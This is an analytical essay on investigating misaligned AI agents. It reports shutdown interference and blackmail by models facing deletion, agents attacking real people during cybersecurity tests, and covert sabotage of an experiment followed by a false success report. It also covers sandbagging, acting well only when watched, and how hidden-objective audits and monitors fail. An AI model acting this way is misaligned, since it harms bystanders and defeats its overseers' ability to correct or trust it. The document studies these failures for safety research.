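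Palisade Research, which ran the original experiment, has disputed this explanation. In its later tests, clearer instructions affected how often models interfered with the shutdown, but some models still interfered when explicitly told not to. Conflicting instructions may therefore explain the behavior of the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested, but not that of every model.

Prompts can also suggest a motive to the model. Hopman and colleagues studied a scenario in which models facing deletion blackmail someone. The prompt asked the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that request reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. Most of the apparent self-preservation therefore depended on the request, but the request doesn't explain the remaining 18%, which is still a high rate of blackmail.

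### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

Mythos 5 attacked real people during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model referred to its targets as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios reported that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to avoid using it. Rerunning the agent could help show whether it attacked because it believed its targets were fictional. If so, learning that they were real should have stopped it.

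Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this prediction. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information. These indicated or stated that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let Mythos 5 continue the task, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it direct questions about the situation.

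With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. So, at least if the model's answers reflect what it believed while working, a false belief that the facts could correct can't explain its behavior.

A model may answer a question correctly when asked but never consider it during the task, as with Kimi K2 Thinking. Across the models that continued the attack, only 11–57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may have been able to say that the target was real without having considered the consequences. This is worse than an honest mistake, but it isn't clearly a decision to harm someone.

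Forbidding the attack was much more effective at stopping it than giving the agent more information. When Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit instruction not to attack on top of the 16 facts, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%, which is still alarming given an explicit ban. They didn't report testing the ban without the other additions, so we don't know how much effect it has alone. The large drop suggests that the agent is set on completing its task and gives far more weight to stated rules than to harm to outsiders. If it had been aiming to harm the target, the ban should have made less difference.

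Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven compared, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

### Did the task distort the model's reasoning?

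Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the wish to complete the task influences what the model concludes about the facts. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the target was real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. For example, it inferred that the person was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence either way.

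Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, which counts against a simple lack of ability as the explanation. Every invalid argument the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Random errors should have gone in both directions, as they should have with Claudius's prices.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence here than it was for Claudius, because the target really was a person. Arguments for a false conclusion are mostly bad, whereas a true conclusion can usually be supported with valid ones, so even an unbiased reasoner's invalid arguments would tend to favor "simulated". A better test would reverse the incentive, so that the model could complete its task only if the target were real. If its bad arguments then favored "real", the task would be the likely cause.

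Anthropic found a similar pattern in the four incidents in which a configuration error let Claude models break into real systems. The company showed individual results from Mythos 5's incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognize signs of a real system. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original's instructions had said that it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

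The chain of thought provides more telling evidence. Several times, when Mythos 5 found signs that the internet was real, it wrote that its plan would work whether or not it was in a simulation. A belief doesn't explain an action the agent would take without it. Consistent with this, stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

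Two other Claude models in these incidents had different problems. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so a false belief about permission explains much of its behavior. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its surroundings were real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. Stopping the first time may have been luck, and an investigator with only that run would have judged the model too kindly.

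Anthropic changed its judgment during the investigation. In July 2026 it had described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and it found no evidence that Claude had any goal beyond the assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That last finding has the same weakness as the search for concealment in Kimi K2 Thinking, although Anthropic could study the agents' behavior over 10 to 34 hours of work in each run.

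Mythos 5's behavior is hard to classify as either a mistake or misalignment. It had enough information to know that it was harming a real person, and it said so when asked, but it may have avoided drawing that conclusion while it worked. Under UK AISI's broader definition, this is an alignment failure either way. Giving such an agent better information about its situation would not be enough to make it safe.

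### When the model notices the test

Replays have to take place in simulated environments to avoid repeating a real attack. A model that notices this may behave differently, and the effect depends on what it notices. Aditya and Gerson distinguish simulation awareness, in which the model thinks its surroundings are artificial, from evaluation awareness, in which it also infers what the test is measuring and adjusts its behavior to influence the result. Simulation awareness may make an agent look worse than it is, because attacking an imaginary person harms nobody, while evaluation awareness may make it look better, because an agent that knows its ethics are being tested can behave well just during the test.

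The distinction is hard to apply. In some runs, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that the funding email might be a test. Aditya and Gerson classify this as simulation awareness because the model gave warnings at nearly the same rate in those runs as in the others. But in at least one run it described the scenario as a test of ethical decision-making in AI, which is close to what the test was measuring. The similar rates suggest that mentioning a test made no difference, but they don't establish whether the model suspected a test in other runs without saying so. Aditya and Gerson sensibly dropped the runs that mentioned a test from their main analysis, but the remaining runs could still include unspoken suspicion.

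Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises to see how common such attacks are, and encountered both kinds of awareness. The table shows how often each model tried to complete an attack on an outsider, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
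| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

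Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have an attack rate of 0%, but their stated reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its 0% may reflect a lack of opportunity or ability. We expect it would attack more often if attacking were easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because it nearly always correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated. It might behave differently in a real exercise, though its attacks still went beyond its instructions.

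The newer Claude models look far better than Mythos 5, but they are much more likely to suspect that someone is testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though when the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it recognized a test of alignment 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better motives and how much from better recognition of tests.

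One could also vary the model's awareness of being tested by making some versions of the exercise more obviously artificial and leaving the rest unchanged. If the model attacked less often as the purpose of the test became clearer, its good results would deserve less trust. Awareness can also make misbehavior more likely. Lindner and colleagues describe Gemini models that recognized which misaligned action a test was designed to detect and took it on purpose, perhaps treating it as the expected answer.

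Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. Mythos 5 said the same about real people, so the statement alone doesn't show that a model would stop outside the simulation. This is a good reason not to dismiss such behavior, but it doesn't show how often the behavior would occur in the real world. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These replays could not distinguish a model that attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation from a much more dangerous one that decides it is in a simulation whenever that is convenient.

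To measure how often the whole procedure gives the wrong answer, investigators have to test it on agents whose motives they already know, such as models that researchers have trained to have secret goals. They can't measure this with agents whose motives are unknown, because they can't check whether the answers are right.

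## Checking for a misaligned objective that the agent may conceal

Random errors make an agent's objective harder to infer, but an investigator can average them out by collecting more data. More data may not help if the agent is hiding its objective, because the agent can keep behaving well as long as someone is watching.

### Why more observation may not help

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent has a misaligned objective. Suppose also that a misaligned agent would misbehave at random in 1% of test runs, and that a well-meaning agent would never misbehave. A misaligned agent would then have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without misbehaving (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean runs should lower the investigator's estimate of the chance that the agent is misaligned from 5% to about 0.3%.

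Now suppose that a misaligned agent acts exactly like a well-meaning one whenever someone is observing it. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | misaligned) / P(result | well-meaning).

A clean run is certain under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 5% after 300 clean runs or any larger number. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) warn that direct audits of powerful models could become uninformative in this way.

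A real agent might not recognize every test. If it recognizes 98% of them and misbehaves in half of the rest, it again misbehaves in 1% of runs. As long as it misses tests at random, 300 clean runs are as strong evidence as before. But it may recognize every test that a particular program generates, in which case more tests from that program provide no further evidence.

The investigator therefore needs evidence that is harder for the agent to control than its behavior in tests. The agent can't change the records of its training afterward. These records may contain documents or rewards that would teach a bad objective, although the agent may not have learned that objective. The agent's internal activity may be harder to disguise than its answers, but a tool that reads this activity may fail to distinguish planning a deception from merely thinking about one. The agent may also admit its objective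 if the investigator can overcome the agent's tendency to deny it.

Another option is to study the agent in situations it doesn't distinguish from ordinary use. Scenarios that an auditing program invents from scratch often contain inconsistencies that reveal they are tests. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method in which an auditing model continues records of real, harmless coding sessions for several turns. The opening is therefore real, but the agent could still notice something odd in the continuation.

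### Looking for a known secret objective

Researchers test how well such evidence works by planting a secret objective in a model and asking auditors who don't know it to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model aimed to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that aim. As a result, it had learned dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to savory recipes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found this objective.

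Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly, using chat, a search of the training data and tools for reading the model's internal activity. Under realistic conditions, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The training-data search and the internal tools were key to winning. The agent may succeed less often on other models, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game.

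An investigating agent can find many symptoms without finding the objective. In one long run that Anthropic published, the agent first suspected a commercial bias from reward-model training, then blamed fictional research papers in the training data, and finally blamed a large body of fabricated content on many subjects. It was 95% confident in this last explanation and listed 139 behaviors. All three explanations concern where the habits came from, and none includes the model's aim of exploiting reward models. The list also includes habits that many ordinary models share, such as preferring long answers, so its length is not evidence that it is accurate.

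In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) report 96% accuracy on a version of the same model. They trained a second "honest persona" into the model, which stays inactive until the model has answered and then reviews the answer. The 96% isn't comparable with the 42%, because judging whether a particular answer exploits a flaw is easier than working out an unknown objective.

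### Success rates across many models

*AuditBench* tests auditing on 14 planted behaviors, because a single secret objective can't show how well auditing works in general. Its 56 models are based on Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of the behaviors, such as flattering users, promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, or making up citations about AI safety. All were also trained not to confess. An investigator agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

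| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and push the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and have a helper model write the openings of many answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and have the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and have the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

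The most successful tools took the model out of its usual role, where it had learned to deny its behavior. For example, one planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the four versions of this model.

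Extra tools sometimes made the results worse. Models that the investigator had pushed toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. In other cases the investigator had the right evidence and didn't use it. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. A tool showed activity related to programming competitions inside this model, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding.

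A model's training affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. On these harder models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

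Even among the harder models, which deny their behavior when asked, many still show it in ordinary conversation, so observation can help reveal their objectives. For example, a model that always flatters people will also flatter an auditor who talks to it. These success rates therefore measure how well auditors find behavior that a model shows but denies, which is easier than finding behavior that it shows only when it isn't being observed.

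### Audits that include innocent models

Every model in *AuditBench* has something to find, so an investigator that suspected every model would always be right. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game in which false alarms counted. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

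A blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct test answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but training sometimes improved innocent models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

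In the first phase, the team accused half of the guilty models and all of the innocent ones, so an accusation was, if anything, evidence that a model was innocent. Five models and one team are far too few to estimate an error rate. The red team had also designed the innocent models to look suspicious, which developers don't do on purpose in ordinary training. Still, the game shows that success in finding planted behaviors is little evidence of an audit's reliability unless the audit is also tested on innocent models.

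### Whether planted objectives resemble real ones

Success rates at finding planted objectives are useful only if they carry over to objectives that arise by accident in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this on small models with about one billion parameters. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, and matched how often the resulting models showed each quirk. One of their tools, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity, led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average. It did so only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had mixed the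 quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real objective would arise. When they trained new models on the outputs of the first ones, the tool succeeded 16.3% of the time.

Planting a behavior can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with a planted decision rule and found that their training had damaged them. The models scored 86% as high as the original model on chat quality and 47% as high on natural-looking reasoning. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by a gentler method, a simple tool for reading words from the models' internal activity improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. They saw a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models.

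These results differ in direction, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the published success rates. Each shows that a rate measured with one training method may not hold for another.

Sometimes a model barely shows the behavior planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 smaller *AuditBench* models, using preregistered criteria. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than the ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have made a mistake.

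### Asking the model

Asking an agent for its objective would be the quickest way to learn it, and models seem able to describe some of what training has taught them. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) trained models on examples of a policy, such as choosing risky options, without describing the policy. The models could then describe it themselves, for example by saying that they take risks. Some could also report a policy that applied only when certain words appeared in the prompt.

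In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) checked whether such reports change when a model's behavior changes. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored how harmful the models' answers were from 0 to 1 and had the models rate themselves on the same scale.

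| Training | Observed harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, observed harm correlated at 0.79 with self-rated harm and at 0.90 with the harmful intentions models expressed in hypothetical choices. The 15 include untouched, damaged and repaired models, so the correlations mainly show that the ratings differ between these groups, not that a rating could identify the worse of two similar models.

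The second row of the table suggests that self-ratings are not a reliable way to check a repair. The ratings fell almost to nothing while much of the harm remained, mostly in the two smaller models. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question. A model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time has a 65% chance of giving at least one in ten tries, yet it could still accurately rate itself as mostly harmless.

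Nobody had trained these models to hide anything. For models that do hide something, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviors in hundreds of models and trained a single add-on to make each model describe its own behavior. An investigator with this tool succeeded 59% of the time on *AuditBench*, the highest rate so far, though barely above the 58.0% for continuing plain texts.

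Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a copy of the model that exploits reward models. With the add-on, the model admitted 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without it. But it never stated the objective behind all the habits, which was to get high scores from reward models. Like Anthropic's auditing agent, the add-on was better at finding habits than at finding their purpose. This may be because each model used to train the add-on had only one behavior to report.

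A model may also report a hidden behavior it doesn't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, applied the same add-on to models with seven other hidden behaviors. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviors to 0% for others. Where the add-on failed, the model reported wrong behaviors more than 95% of the time. Their own method, which needs the data used to train the model, produced some correct reports in every case and roughly halved the rate of false ones.

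Even an ordinary model may make up a goal when pressed to reveal one. Prasanna and colleagues pressed a Llama model with no planted goal, and it often claimed a goal of keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. In 9% of its answers, the claimed goal matched a behavior that other researchers had planted in a different model. After the Llama model was trained on the outputs of another ordinary model, the figure reached 16.5%. An investigator should therefore treat a confession as a lead and check how often models with no planted goal make the same one.

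### What a positive or negative result is worth

The chance that a suspected model is misaligned depends both on the audit's error rates and on how common misaligned objectives are among models like it. Suppose that 5% of models have a misaligned objective, and that an audit detects it 70% of the time and wrongly flags 10% of the other models. Out of 1,000 models, we would expect the following:

| | Audit accuses | Audit clears | Total |
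|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Not misaligned | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flagged models are misaligned, so a positive result raises the probability that a model is misaligned from 5% to 27%. A negative result lowers it to 15/870, or 1.7%. A positive result is a good reason to investigate further, but the model is still probably not misaligned.

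A second audit with the same error rates would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first audit's. In that case, 24.5 misaligned models and 9.5 others would test positive twice, so a model with two positive results would have a 72% chance of being misaligned. If the second audit always repeated the first one's result, it would add nothing. The table also includes an audit that repeats the first result half the time and is otherwise independent.

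| Results | Independent | Repeats half the time | Always repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 72% | 36% | 27% |
| One positive, one negative | 11% | 11% | Cannot happen |
| Both negative | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Two audits that share a weakness, such as asking a model about its goals with and without an add-on, can provide little more evidence than one. Investigators can estimate how much the audits' errors overlap by running both on models whose objectives they know and counting how often both are wrong about the same model.

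Real tests can be much weaker than the one in this example. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on described sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models, but also in 15.8% of answers from *AuditBench* models that don't sandbag. One answer describing sandbagging would therefore raise the probability that a model sandbags from 5% to about 10%. More answers from the same model would probably share the same errors, so they would add less evidence than independent answers would.

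The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on what share of models are misaligned, which no one has measured. With the same audit, a model that tests positive has a 6.6% chance of being misaligned if 1% of models are, and a 64% chance if 20% are. An investigator should therefore report the audit's error rates and show this chance for several assumed shares.

Auditors would also have to measure the 70% detection rate on models with planted objectives. A model that conceals its objective perfectly might set off the audit only 10% of the time, the same rate as an aligned model. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the chance that the model is misaligned would stay at 5% whatever the audit found.

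### How much evidence a claim needs

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of misalignment claim more than they show. The paper distinguishes three kinds of evidence, which support different claims.

| Evidence | What it supports | How to get it | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | The model does this at a certain rate in a certain setting | Measure a clearly defined behavior | Monitoring, further study, disclosure |
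| Functional | The behavior reliably causes harm in realistic use | Vary users, wording and settings, and involve real people if the harm is to people | Limits on deployment, regulation |
| Causal | The behavior happens for a particular reason | Intervene, and test rival explanations | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

A claim that a model has a misaligned objective is causal, because it explains why the model acts as it does. Gupta and colleagues think researchers often make such claims with only behavioral evidence. They say researchers who have only that evidence should weaken their claims to match it.

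Their experiments also show how uncertain behavioral evidence can be. When they scored the same answers with different judging rules, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then trained a model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of 6% after some other training would therefore mean little without a comparison like this. Existing deception detectors also often flagged a model as deceptive when it was being sarcastic or reciting a line someone had given it.

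However, waiting for strong evidence may delay the response to a serious danger. Gupta and colleagues discuss this objection and cite Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who point out that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify precautions as long as nobody presents it as strong.

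That reply settles much of the dispute, because the evidence needed to act depends on the stakes. If holding back a model does harm C and releasing a misaligned one does harm L, holding it back is worthwhile when the chance of misalignment is greater than C/L. This means L must be more than about four times C if the chance is 27%, and more than about 58 times C if it is 1.7%. A company could reasonably hold back a model that it believes is probably aligned, but it should then state that belief.

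The reply works less well for concealed objectives. Gupta and colleagues suggest that functional evidence strengthens the case for limits on deployment, but a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity causes no harm that investigators could measure beforehand. Requiring such evidence would exempt the models that are best at concealment. Gupta and colleagues allow the threshold to depend on the relative harms of false alarms and misses, and that flexibility seems warranted here. Evidence from training data or internal activity may have to be enough.

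### What to report about a suspected objective

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated job at an AI company in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would stop a model from reporting on itself. After its manager overruled it, Gemini secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the manager asked detailed questions. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs, and in 8 others it interfered but told the team.

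A report should first list the rival explanations and what each one predicts. The rivals here might include the following.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model wants to protect other models | It won't interfere if the experiment removes something unrelated to a model's reports about itself |
| It is playing the part that its files gave it, as a colleague who had already objected | It will interfere less often if the files contain no earlier objections |
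| It suspects a test and acts out the story | It will interfere mostly in the runs where it mentions a test |

The results should come next, including inconclusive ones. In 12 of the 20 runs, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues rightly call this weak evidence. They also give ranges for their rates, which matters with so few runs. The model interfered in 11 of the 20 runs overall, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%.

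Lynch and colleagues say they were looking for failures and adjusted this scenario while trying it on certain models, including this one, so they warn against using it to rank models. *Gram* (2026), an audit by Google DeepMind, tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them a reason to sabotage. It found misbehavior in about 2–3% of runs, far below the 11 out of 20 in this scenario. It attributes many of the cases it found to overeagerness.

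The report should also state its assumptions. In this case, they are that the language model sorted the runs into categories correctly and that the agent's written reasoning was related to why it acted. The report should then state how likely each explanation still is and what result would change that judgment.

If an audit finds no misaligned objective, its report should state how often the same audit detects one that is present, and in what kind of model that rate was measured. A detection rate of 20% would be close to the average for the hardest models in *AuditBench*. If an audit with that rate also wrongly flags 10% of models that have no misaligned objective, a clean result lowers a 5% prior probability of misalignment only to 4.5%.
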